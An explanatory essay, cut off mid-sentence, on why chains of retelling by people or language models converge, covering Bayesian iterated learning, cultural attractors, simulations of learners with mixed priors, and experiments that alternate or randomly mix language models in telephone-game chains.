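# Mixing Different Language Models, or Models and People, as a Check on Convergence

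## What transmission chains are and why they converge

In a transmission chain, such as the children's game of telephone, each participant reworks the previous participant's output and passes it on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought the method into the laboratory in 1932. One person reproduced a folk tale or an account of a sporting event, the next person worked from that reproduction, and so on, with detail lost along the way. More recently, researchers have replaced the people with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When every participant, or transmitter, is a copy of one model, the text tends to drift toward what that model usually writes. An obvious remedy is to mix the transmitters, by passing the text through several different models or by alternating people and models. Whether this helps depends on why an unmixed, or homogeneous, chain converges.

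In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, for 50 steps. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. For every pairing of model and instruction, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, 100 chains in all, and scored the text at each step for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The scores late in a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so a test of single outputs would have missed much of the change. Open-ended instructions made the chains converge more strongly than the instruction to rephrase.

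An invented example gives the flavour of such a drift:

- Start: "Our landlord kept the deposit out of spite, and the whole street knows what he is."
- Step 1: "Our landlord refused to return the deposit, and the neighbours are angry about it."
- Step 2: "A dispute over a deposit has upset tenants on our street."
- Step 3: "Disputes over deposits can be stressful for tenants and landlords alike."
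- Step 4: "Clear communication helps tenants and landlords resolve disputes over deposits."

Each sentence is an acceptable rewrite of the one before it, but the accusation is gone by the second step, and by the fourth nobody could tell whether the chain began with a tenant's complaint or a landlord's.

### Iterated learning

The clearest account of this forgetting comes from the study of language. In the iterated learning model, which the linguist Simon Kirby introduced in 2001, a learner hears some utterances, forms a hypothesis about the language behind them, and produces new utterances from which the next learner learns. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when the learners follow Bayes' rule:

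P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(h) is the prior, the weight a learner gives to hypothesis h before hearing any data; P(d | h) is the probability of the data d if h is true; and P(h | d) is the posterior, the weight h should have after the learner hears the data. The prior includes everything, innate or not, that makes a hypothesis easy or hard for the learner to adopt. For a language model, the counterpart is what the model tends to produce before taking its input into account.

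Suppose that every learner has the same prior and samples from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 wins seven times in ten. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a late learner with hypothesis h then approaches P(h), whatever the first learner heard. The core of the proof is short. Imagine a chain that has already arrived, so that the current learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. That learner's utterances have overall probability P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability

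Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to one. The prior reproduces itself. Standard results on Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, add that the chain will get there from any start, provided that every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not fall into a fixed cycle. Less formally, the starting text is a single piece of evidence that reaches later learners only at second hand, while the prior acts afresh at every step.

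Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the theorem with two languages. The learners' prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6. The two languages call for the same response in half of all situations, each learner observes one response, and speakers make errors 5 per cent of the time. Their formulas then yield these probabilities that a later learner speaks the first language:

| Steps after the first speaker | First speaker used language 1 | First speaker used language 2 |
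|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Each step removes about 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.6. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, each step removes only about half, so the chain still converges to 0.6, but more slowly.

A chain has converged when its starting language no longer affects its output. Different chains can still produce different outputs, and at any late step four chains in ten produce the second language. How varied the outputs are depends on how broad the prior is. *Model 16*, a tutorial on simulating iterated learning, shows this with a grammatical choice between two forms. Each learner hears ten utterances, and the first learner hears five of each form. After one learner, the results look much the same whether the prior favours regular languages, mixed ones or neither. After twenty learners, chains with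 a prior for regularity use one form or the other almost exclusively, chains with a prior for mixture cluster around five of each, and chains with a flat prior are spread evenly over every possible count.

The theorem depends on sampling. If learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis, the first language in the two-language example ends up with a probability of about 0.95 instead of 0.6. This is because when an observation fits both languages equally well, a sampler still picks the second language four times in ten, while a learner who always takes the more probable one never does. Any prior for the first language between 0.5 and 0.95 leads to the same 0.95, because the overlap between the languages and the error rate now determine the end point. *Model 16* describes the effect as exaggeration of the prior, which is right for most cases, but when the two languages don't overlap, the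 formula gives an even split, which is weaker than the learners' own preference.

A language model fits neither description exactly. It usually picks each word at random, and a setting called temperature can shift the choice toward the most likely word, but picking word by word need not amount to sampling a hypothesis from a posterior. Researchers have still found the theorem useful for measuring priors, since the end of a long chain should reveal the prior of its members. Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, had more than 1,200 people guess the hidden links in networks of friendships, borders and trails, and cites earlier work that applied the method to the moral categories of words and to language models. The theorem and the method both assume that participants share one prior. Mixing transmitters breaks that assumption, and a chain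 whose learners have different priors need not settle on any one of them or on their average.

### Attractors

Anthropologists called the end points of such processes attractors before the Bayesian analysis existed. In cultural attraction theory, which goes back to Dan Sperber's work in the 1980s, an attractor is a kind of output that retellings move toward from many different starting points. People copy stories, techniques and beliefs inexactly, and if their small changes tend in the same direction, the changes add up and a stable form emerges.

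Even a weak bias can be enough to make groups converge. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. Individuals thought about the material in considerably different ways, but the groups arrived at predictable category systems because a slight bias toward particular judgments drew them together. Assembling a varied set of participants may therefore not prevent convergence, since they can differ in many respects and still share the bias that causes it.

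A prior belongs to a transmitter, while an attractor belongs to the whole process, including the instruction and the amount of information that each step passes on. The two are easy to confuse because in the sampling theorem the chain ends at the prior. They differ when learners always choose the most likely hypothesis. In that case, many different priors lead to the same end point, and one prior can lead to different end points as the overlap between languages changes. Perez and colleagues define an attractor as the point at which another round of transmission would leave a text's properties unchanged, partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. They describe each attractor by its position, which is where the chain is heading, and its strength, which is how completely the chain loses the influence of its starting point. Changing the instruction can change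 both, even when the model stays the same.

### Machines as participants in culture

Laboratory chains matter more widely only if text outside the laboratory also passes through models. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Culture* that it does, and that machines now take part in all three processes by which culture evolves: variation, in which new forms appear; transmission, in which they pass from one person to another; and selection, in which some survive at the expense of others. Chatbots are a new channel of transmission, and recommender algorithms change what people see and learn from one another. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, give an example of variation from the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol departed sharply from human convention.

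AlphaGo's move also suggests that machine culture need not mean sameness, because a machine can widen the range of what people consider, and people can then decide what to keep. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes a similarly modest claim about language: machine-written material is one input to linguistic change, and people and institutions select from it. The basic iterated learning model has no such selection, so each learner learns from whatever it receives. *Model 16* gives germ theory as an example of culture departing from what comes naturally to people, since it replaced the more intuitive theory that bad air causes disease. A person in a chain of models might therefore matter in two ways, by having different biases from the models and by refusing to pass on a poor version.

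Machine culture also contains two kinds of repetition, and results about one do not automatically apply to the other. In the chains of Perez and colleagues, the models are frozen and only the text changes. In a training loop, developers retrain models on model output, so the models change too. The convergence theorem requires every learner to start from the same prior. It can serve as an idealisation of a frozen chain, but it does not cover a loop in which each model starts from its predecessor's altered state, because the prior then changes. Such loops can lead to model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear.

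### What a check could change

A check on convergence could slow the drift, move its end point, or preserve several end points. In simulations by Griffiths and Kalish, when learners chose a language by sampling, receiving more utterances from their predecessors made them keep a language for longer but didn't change the eventual distribution of languages. Slowing the drift may be enough if a text is passed on only four or five times, but it helps little over hundreds of steps. Moving the end point still has an effect in long chains, but the chain can forget its start just as thoroughly, and the new end point may be no better than the old one.

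For a process to have several possible end points, the starting text must continue to affect the outcome, or separate chains must at least be able to settle in different places. Griffiths and Kalish describe the extreme case, in which two languages never call for the same response and speakers never err. Every learner can then identify the previous learner's language, so the chain keeps its starting language forever. With any overlap or noise, the chain can switch from one language to the other, and the influence of the starting language begins to fade.

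Anyone measuring these effects has to decide which kind of diversity to count. Diversity within a chain is how much the successive outputs of one chain or group differ, and diversity between chains is how much separate chains or groups differ at the same stage. The simulations in *Model 16* show that one can be low while the other is high. Under a strong prior for regularity, one chain may produce the same form almost every time while another settles on the opposite form, so diversity is low within chains and high between them. The reverse could happen in mixed chains that alternate an ornate model with a terse one. Successive texts in each chain would differ, even if a hundred such chains all ended in the same alternation. An experimenter would report that mixing had worked if they looked only within the chains, but that it had failed if they compared the chains with each other.

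The distinction matters for moral discussion because a single debate can air many arguments even when separate debates all reach the same verdict. People now write about right and wrong with the help of models, and some of that writing can become training data for later models. Han and colleagues describe how models influence which behaviours people regard as acceptable or moral, and how the behaviour of people who use AI systems shapes future datasets. If a model habitually turns accusations into advice about communication, as in the landlord example, later models could learn from text that contains fewer accusations. This possibility is a reason to study the drift, but for morals it is still a conjecture. Perez and colleagues tracked four properties of texts, but not moral position, which could stay the same while all four changed or disappear while they barely changed. Most experiments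 with mixed chains use stories, paraphrases and simple tasks, so applying their results to moral argument assumes that a moral claim changes in retelling much as a story does.

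## Simulated learners with different priors

A long chain of learners reveals their prior when they all share one, but when their priors differ, the learners with the strongest biases often influence the result more than their numbers would suggest. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested mixed chains in four sets of simulations and an experiment with people. They found that a long chain doesn't reliably produce each hypothesis in proportion to the number of learners who favor it, or reliably settle on a compromise that weights all learners equally. For example, if one learner in ten leans toward a hypothesis and the rest lean toward another, the chain may not produce the first hypothesis a tenth of the time.

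### Learning a grammatical rule

In the first simulation, each learner hears ten sentences of an invented language, estimates how often its sentences follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten new sentences for the next learner. The prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if the learner had already heard *a* sentences that follow the rule and *b* that break it. Weakly biased learners have the prior Beta(2, 1). They expect two sentences in three to follow the rule, but this expectation is based on only three imaginary sentences, so ten real ones easily outweigh it. Strongly biased learners have the prior Beta(1, 10). They expect one sentence in eleven to follow the rule, and this expectation has the weight of eleven imaginary sentences. Each chain has 20 learners and starts with five sentences that follow the rule and five that break it. Navarro and colleagues averaged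 the results over 100,000 chains.

Starting from 50 per cent rule-following sentences, chains of weakly biased learners rose to 67 per cent and chains of strongly biased learners fell to 9 per cent, so both ended at their own prior. When half the learners were of each type, the average prior was 38 per cent, but the chains settled at 27 per cent. Mixing lowered the weakly biased learners' rate from 67 to 36 per cent, but raised the strongly biased learners' rate only from 9 to 17.5 per cent. The spread of results also didn't match an even mix of the two priors, which would have put many chains near zero and many others near ten rule-following sentences out of ten.

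A little algebra explains the numbers. A learner who hears x rule-following sentences out of n will, on average, follow the rule at the rate

(a + x) / (a + b + n) = w × m + (1 − w) × x/n

Here m = a/(a + b) is the prior mean, and a + b is the strength of the prior. The weight w = (a + b)/(a + b + n) is the share of the output that comes from the prior instead of the input. In this simulation, w is 11/21 (0.52) for a strongly biased learner and 3/13 (0.23) for a weakly biased one.

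If each step is equally likely to go to either type, the long-run average p must stay the same after one more step:

p = ½ [w₁m₁ + (1 − w₁)p] + ½ [w₂m₂ + (1 − w₂)p]

Solving for p gives

p = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

With the values above, p is 0.27, which matches the simulation. Putting 0.27 into the first formula gives the two types' figures of 36 and 17.5 per cent. Each learner's prior therefore counts in proportion to how little the learner's output depends on its input. The chain settles at the plain average only when both types have the same weight.

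Navarro and colleagues also tried weighting each learner by the strength of its prior, which would give weights of 11 to 3 here. They found that this didn't quite predict the outcome, and concluded that the end point is not obviously predictable. In this model, the average outcome is predictable once the weights account for how much each learner hears, but the full distribution of outcomes is harder to predict.

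### A worked example

As an illustration, take two invented learners who each hear ten utterances. Learner A has a prior mean of 0.9 and a prior strength of 15, so its weight is 15/25 = 0.6. Learner B has a prior mean of 0.3 and a strength of 2.5, so its weight is 2.5/12.5 = 0.2. If the current share of rule-following utterances is x, then A's output will average 0.54 + 0.4x and B's will average 0.06 + 0.8x. When A and B take turns at random, half and half, the chain settles at

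(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

The average of the two priors, weighted by headcount, is only 0.6. When A and B strictly alternate, the chain moves between about 0.83 after A and 0.72 after B. The next table also gives each chain's speed, measured as the share of the initial distance to the end point that remains.

| Chain | Long-run average | Distance left after 2 steps | Distance left after 10 steps |
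|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.90 | 16% | 0.01% |
| B only | 0.30 | 64% | 11% |
| A and B in random order | 0.75 | 36% | 0.6% |
| A and B alternating | 0.83 after A, 0.72 after B | 32% | 0.3% |

Each step multiplies the distance by 0.4 with A alone, 0.8 with B alone and 0.6 in the random mix. The mix therefore drifts more slowly than a chain of A's but faster than a chain of B's.

Mixing also replaces the systematic difference between chains with a difference within each chain. Ten chains of A learners and ten chains of B learners end at 0.9 and 0.3 on average. If the same learners form twenty mixed chains, all twenty have the same expected end point, though single chains still fluctuate around it because ten utterances are a small sample. Within each chain in the random mix, the A learners' outputs average 0.84 and the B learners' average 0.66.

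A small minority can have a large effect when everyone else has little bias. In a variant of the first simulation, 95 per cent of learners had the flat prior Beta(1, 1) and 5 per cent had Beta(100, 1), which strongly favours the rule. Averaged across learners, the prior probability of following the rule was about 52 per cent, yet the chains followed it almost 80 per cent of the time. The weighting formula gives almost 80 per cent if each learner passes on about 100 sentences, but 61 per cent if each passes on ten. After hearing 100 sentences, an unbiased learner reproduces their proportions almost exactly, while a learner with a prior strength of 101 is still influenced about equally by its prior and by what it heard. When the learners always chose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the same 5 per cent brought almost the whole population to the rule by the hundredth step.

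If chains of language models behave at all like this, the models that preserve a text most faithfully will have the least influence on where it ends up. Adding several of them to a chain with one model that rewrites everything in its own way would slow the text's drift but do little to change its direction.

### Jurors who read each other's votes

The second simulation varies how much learners trust one another. Twelve jurors take a straw poll one at a time, and each can see the previous juror's vote. Some jurors, whom Navarro and colleagues call goats, ignore that vote. They give the plaintiff a 40 per cent chance of being in the right and vote accordingly. The others, called sheep, start from 60 per cent and assume that the previous vote is correct nine times in ten. A sheep's confidence in the plaintiff rises to 93 per cent if the previous juror voted for the plaintiff and falls to 14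 per cent if not.

In a jury of sheep, the probability of a vote for the plaintiff climbs from 60 per cent to about 67 per cent by the twelfth juror. The most common result is that all twelve vote for the plaintiff, and the next most common is that all twelve vote for the defendant. Although the jurors share a prior and sample from their posterior, the probability doesn't end at 60 per cent, because each juror counts the previous vote as new evidence even though they all watched the same trial. As a result, jurors with too little confidence in their own judgment become overconfident as a group. A language model would make the same mistake if it took another model's draft as independent confirmation when both had learned from much the same text.

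In a jury of half sheep and half goats, the priors average 50 per cent and the end points of the two unmixed chains average 54 per cent. The mixed chain settled at 43 per cent, close to the goats, because sheep adjust to goats but goats don't adjust to anyone. There is a small discrepancy in the numbers. In an earlier conference paper by Navarro and colleagues (2017), sheep trust the previous vote 95 per cent of the time, and the equations give 43 per cent for that value. With 90 per cent trust they give about 45 per cent, so the goats dominate at either value.

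### Sorting items into categories

The third simulation uses learners that are not explicitly Bayesian. Eight items are evenly spaced along a line, and each belongs to category X or category Y. A learner sees four labelled items, then labels the other four by their similarity to the examples. Similarity falls with distance d as exp(−λd). When λ is 0.1, an item one step away counts as about 90 per cent similar, so distant examples matter nearly as much as close ones. When λ is 10, the nearest example almost entirely determines the label. The next learner trains on a random selection of the previous learner's labelled items, with at least one from each category.

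In unmixed chains, learners with λ = 10 produced tidy blocks such as XXXXYYYY, while learners with λ = 0.1 produced arrangements barely more orderly than chance. Learners with λ = 0.1 also strongly favoured categories of unequal size, such as seven items against one, whereas those with λ = 10 did so only weakly.

Navarro and colleagues then mixed learners with λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10 in one chain. The learners' differences in orderliness mostly survived, but their differences in category size almost vanished, as all of them began to produce similarly uneven categories. Learners with a strong preference for unevenness kept creating it, and the others, with no strong preference, largely kept what they received. Navarro and colleagues write that they had not foreseen which of the two properties mixing would affect.

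### Strength, distance, numbers and channel width

The fourth set of simulations varies one factor at a time. Learners pass on numerical judgments, each with some random error. One group has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other has a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/3, so the judgments its members receive change their beliefs less. In the basic setting, the groups are the same size and three judgments are passed on at each step. Navarro and colleagues ran 5,000 chains for every setting and recorded the learners' beliefs after 50 steps.

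Both groups moved toward the second group's position when that group was made more confident, given a prior further from the first group's, or made larger. Passing on more judgments also brought the groups together, but almost entirely by moving the less confident group toward the more confident one. The first group's prior counts as much as one judgment and the second group's as much as nine. With one judgment per step, the weighting formula puts their average beliefs at 0.32 and 0.96, and with ten it puts them at 0.76 and 0.92.

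Populations rarely divide into two groups, so Navarro and colleagues also gave every learner its own prior mean. They varied whether the population was symmetric or lopsided, and whether the extreme learners, the moderate ones or neither were most confident. In all six combinations, the spread of beliefs fell, from a standard deviation of about 2 to between 0.5 and 1.4. The average moved substantially, from 0 to 1.4, only when the population was lopsided and its extreme members were the most confident. In a symmetric population, confident extremists on opposite sides cancel each other out. Earlier simulations by Ferdinand and Zuidema found no systematic distortion, and Navarro and colleagues suspect this was because all the learners in those simulations held equally strong priors.

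The result in the title *When extremists win* is therefore conditional. Strongly biased learners pull the others toward them in every simulation, but they shift the group average only when nothing balances their pull. Differences between learners narrow under a wider range of conditions, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to preserve variety by mixing learners.

### Australians, Americans and an election

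To test the idea with people, Navarro and colleagues asked participants before Australia's 2016 election who would be prime minister after it. Two of the four options were the leaders of the main parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten. The other two were John Howard, a retired Australian prime minister, and Gordon Brown, a retired British one, neither of whom was standing. Each participant received a randomly chosen recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking. The 320 participants were 196 online workers in the United States and 124 students in Sydney. Another 80 people only assigned probabilities to the four names.

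Without advice, the Australians gave Turnbull 47 per cent and Shorten 35 per cent, while the Americans spread their estimates almost evenly. With advice, 60 per cent of the Americans followed the friend's suggestion, while the Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend said. Navarro and colleagues then built chains from these answers. They treated each person's choice as advice to the next person, whom they picked at random from the participants who had received that advice. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10 to 20 per cent of a chain. In a chain with nine Australians to every American, the Americans chose Turnbull 47 per cent of the time.

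The experiment supports the claim about influence better than it supports the theory about priors. All-American chains chose Brown 42 per cent of the time, although Americans asked directly for their estimates put him at only 23 per cent, so even an unmixed chain didn't reveal its members' stated prior. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people recognised Brown's name, and they warn that chains built by resampling a few hundred answers carry sampling error. The people who resisted advice in this experiment also knew more, so the Americans gained by following them. In the simulations, however, a learner with a strong prior has just as much influence when that prior is wrong. Navarro and colleagues note that this gives people who want influence more than accuracy a reason to sound confident.

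### How far language models resemble these learners

Some researchers already treat language models as Bayesian learners in a chain. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes experiments in which GPT-4 repeatedly made predictions from its own earlier predictions, in 100 chains of 12 steps, to find its prior beliefs about quantities such as human life expectancy. The method assumes that in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without retraining, works like Bayesian inference.

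That assumption holds only approximately. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner makes the same prediction in any order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that reordering examples can change a language model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian updating, although the predictions can remain close to the Bayesian ones. A Bayesian forecaster also cannot expect its predictions to drift in a known direction, a condition called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) builds on tests in which language models violated this property on simple artificial tasks, and proposes a way to make their predictions more consistent. The favourable results come from controlled settings, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that they do not prove anything about arbitrary prompts. A request to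 retell a story or restate a moral argument is far from those settings.

The weighting argument assumes only that a transmitter's average output blends its own habit and its input in roughly constant proportions, not that the transmitter follows Bayes' rule. An experimenter could check this assumption directly. If two texts differ by ten points on a harshness scale and a model's rewrites of them differ by four, the model's habit has a weight of about 0.6 on that scale. The same model's habit might have a weight near zero for characters' names. Given the categorisation result, it would be unwise to assume that one number describes a model's influence on every property of a text, even though real models do carry unequal weight in debates with one another.

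A simple chain also gives each learner only one predecessor. *Bias and population structure in the actuation of sound change* (Kirby and Sonderegger, 2015) models how the pronunciation of a vowel passes through a population. Among learners with no prior, differences between speakers grew without limit when each learner had one teacher, but soon settled at a fixed level when each had two or more. A group of models that read several answers at once may therefore behave differently from models in a chain. Navarro and colleagues report early results in which learners who could judge whom to trust often split into subgroups that communicated only among themselves. Such a split would preserve differences in the population but prevent exchange between the subgroups.

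### Information from outside the chain

In all these simulations, learners get new information only from other learners. Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that chains end somewhere else when learners also observe what their language is about. An earlier conference paper, Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, sets out the derivation. Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that the events people talk about give no clue to which language they speak. Perfors and Navarro drop this assumption, so that seeing events x can make a language h more or less plausible before the learner hears a word. The long-run probability of each language is then approximately

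π(h) = Σ P(h | x) Q(x)

where Q(x) is how often the events x occur in the world and the sum runs over all possible sets of events. The chain ends at the beliefs that learners would form, on average, from their prior and their own observations, without hearing any predecessor. The result requires each learner to see a fairly representative sample of events. If learners observe nothing, the end point is the prior again.

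Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with 36 squares that varied in size and shade. The first person in each chain learned a random made-up word for every square, and each later person learned from the previous person's words. One condition had a gap in size between small and large squares, and another had a gap in shade between dark and light ones. After 20 people, the words in the first condition mainly separated small from large, and those in the second mainly separated dark from light. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final languages scored about 0.7 against the division marked by the gap and below 0.1 against the other. When size and shade both varied evenly, the languages matched neither division. Each condition had only two chains, but the pattern was consistent.

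The learners A and B from the worked example show how this differs from adding another prior. Suppose that, besides ten utterances from its predecessor, each learner hears some from an outside community that follows the rule exactly half the time. The learner gives every utterance equal weight, and the chains then settle at these averages:

| Outside utterances per learner | A only | B only | A and B in random order |
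|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Adding B to a chain of A's lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.75 whatever the true rate is. This brings the average closer to the true rate if that rate is 0.5, but moves it further away if the rate is 0.95. Outside utterances pull every chain toward the true rate, whoever its members are, because they enter again at each step, as the priors do. They also bring separate chains closer together, so a measure of diversity between chains would fall even though every chain had become more accurate.

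In the jury of sheep, each juror wrongly believed that the previous vote added outside information, so the group became more certain without learning anything. A person or model that joins a chain with only the text in front of it contributes another prior. To supply outside information, it would have to look something up, measure something or ask somebody who was there.

This is harder in moral discussion because people disagree about what would count as observing that an act was wrong. In a dispute over a deposit, the lease and the tenant's photographs could keep a chain from losing or inventing facts, but they could not settle whether the landlord had acted out of spite or how much that should matter.

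## Telephone games that alternate two language models

According to the weighting formula, a chain that alternates learners A and B should settle between their two priors. Perez and colleagues tested this with real models in an appendix to their telephone-game study. They alternated two small open models, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, and compared the results with chains of each model alone. The mixed chains often, but not always, headed for a point between the end points of the two single-model chains. How strongly this supports the prediction depends on how they estimated the end points.

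### Measuring position and strength

The 20 starting texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments, chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and comes from a tool that rates the emotional tone of words. Difficulty approximates the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

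For each property, Perez and colleagues plotted the score of the final text against the score of the starting text and fitted a straight line through the 100 chains:

final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If another 50 steps would act on a text in the same way as the first 50, the formula can be applied to its own result again and again. As long as the slope lies between −1 and 1, the values approach a score that the formula leaves unchanged:

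position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − |s|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line for positivity is final = 0.30 + 0.40 × initial. The position is then 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 and the strength is 0.60. A hostile text and a cheerful one would approach each other as follows:

| Steps | Text starting at −0.80 | Text starting at 0.90 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
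| 100 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

A strength of 0.60 means that every 50 steps remove 60 per cent of the gap. As a check, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first ten steps and compared its predictions with the texts at step 50. They judged by eye that the predictions held.

Even when the strength is near 1, the final texts can differ, because chains that no longer depend on their starting texts can still produce different results, as in the two-language example. In the Llama-3-8B chains, the positivity scores formed two clusters. A single line fitted to both clusters can put the attractor between them, where there may be few texts.

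All the single-model chains had slopes in the range that yields an attractor. Attractor strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher when the instruction was to continue a text than when it was to rephrase it, and toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Model size may also matter, since attraction was weaker for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller Llama-3 model.

One of the starting texts is close to a moral argument. A Vietnam veteran tells a man that he is no friend, says the man made a false accusation and refused to apologise, and calls him an arrogant hypocrite. Whether this complaint survived in the GPT-3.5 chains depended on the instruction. After 50 steps of rephrasing, the text still contained the complaint about the false accusation and the missing apology, in a calmer tone. The chain instructed to take inspiration from the text ended with a call for authentic relationships,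 empathy and gratitude, and the chain instructed to continue it ended with a farewell to a dear friend who had died.

### Mistral and Llama in turn

The appendix experiment compares four kinds of chain: Mistral-7B alone, Llama-3-8B alone, and the two alternating, with either Mistral or Llama first. Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors' position and strength for all four properties under all three instructions. They conclude that the mixed chains' attractor is often, but not systematically, between those of the two models. They don't count the exceptions or test whether there are more than expected by chance.

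Mixing could change some properties more than others. In the main experiment, Mistral's attractor for positivity was higher than Llama's by somewhere between 0.15 and 0.64, a large difference on a scale from −1 to 1. For toxicity, both models' attractors were very close to zero, so alternating the models could hardly change the result.

A transmitter that blends its own habit with its input in fixed proportions cannot produce these exceptions. Any mixture of A and B from the earlier example ends between 0.30 and 0.90. Noise is one possible explanation for a result outside that range, since the formula for the attractor's position is very sensitive to the slope when the slope is near 1. With an intercept of 0.05, raising the slope from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the attractor from 0.50 to 1.00.

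The models might also react to each other's texts in ways that neither reacts to its own. For example, one model might add a concluding paragraph to any text that lacks one, while another expands every conclusion into ordinary paragraphs. When either model works alone, the text soon reaches a stable length. When they alternate, the first keeps adding conclusions and the second keeps expanding them, so the text grows longer than either would have made it. If real models interact like this, testing each model separately will not be enough to predict what a mixed chain does.

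The effect of model order is also hard to interpret, because the second model always writes the last text in a chain of 50 strictly alternating steps. Chains that Mistral starts are therefore measured on Llama's output, and chains that Llama starts are measured on Mistral's. A difference between the two orders could come entirely from which model wrote last, as when the A and B chain moves between 0.83 and 0.72. Comparing the texts at steps 49 and 50 would separate this effect from any lasting influence of the first model.

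Perez and colleagues also plot the strength of the mixed attractors, but they draw no conclusion about it. Under the fixed-blend model, if each language model writes 25 of the 50 steps, the mixed slope is the geometric mean of the two single-model slopes. For slopes of 0.1 and 0.6, this gives √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24. The single-model chains would then have strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, and the mixed chain would have a strength of 0.76, closer to that of the more forgetful model. The mixed chain would therefore retain more of its start than a chain of the more forgetful model alone, but less than a chain of the more faithful one.

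Models may not pull on a text equally at every step. If they did, a slope of 0.4 after 50 steps would mean that each step removed less than 2 per cent of the remaining distance. A model could instead change a text a lot at first and then very little once the text is in the model's own style. Alternating two models would disturb that stability, because each would keep receiving text in the other's style.

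### Distortion and convergence

A rephrasing experiment fits this suspicion. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) passed 30 news articles through 100 rounds of rephrasing. Among the single models, Llama-3.1-8B stayed closest to the original wording, followed by Mistral-7B. Chains that combined the two lost more of the original than either did alone, and chains that also included Gemma-2-9B lost the most. The order was the same for factual accuracy, which they measured by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the individual claims in each text against the source article.

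In each round of the main experiments, a model translated an English text into another language and back. One Llama chain that went through Thai began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds, the text described a small car that received compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion on the road.

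For the mixed chains, Mohamed and colleagues chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation instead of alternating them. The table shows the average gradient of the factual score on 150 news articles. A more negative gradient means the score fell faster.

| Language between rounds of English | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Both at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
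| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.035 |

Mohamed and colleagues describe the mixed French chains as slightly worse than either model alone, but on this measure they tie with Mistral. The mixed Thai chains fell between the two models, much closer to Mistral than to Llama. This would be expected if the stronger translator cannot restore details that the weaker one drops. But the standard errors are large, about 0.02 for both the mixed Thai chains and Mistral, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

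Adding languages to the mixed chains made them lose facts faster, but it also added translations to every round. A round through French and Thai takes three translations, while one that also goes through Chinese and German takes five. After ten rounds, the factual score was 0.063 on the shorter route and 0.054 on the longer one, but the texts on the longer route had been translated 50 times instead of 30. Adding Gemma to the shorter route slightly slowed the loss, giving a score of 0.075 at the same point. By round 100, all three versions had fallen to 0.04. Gemma thus helped in translation but not in rephrasing, and the number of different models in a chain does not reliably predict how much the chain will preserve. Lowering the temperature and giving stricter instructions both reduced the damage in chains of Llama alone.

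These measurements don't show whether mixed chains converge less, because Mohamed and colleagues compared each text only with its own source, and convergence depends on the distance between chains. A hundred articles could be equally distorted whether they all turned into the same report about a road accident or into a hundred unrelated pieces of nonsense.

The two quantities are still connected. For any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality,

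distance between ends ≥ distance between starts − distance the first text moved − distance the second text moved

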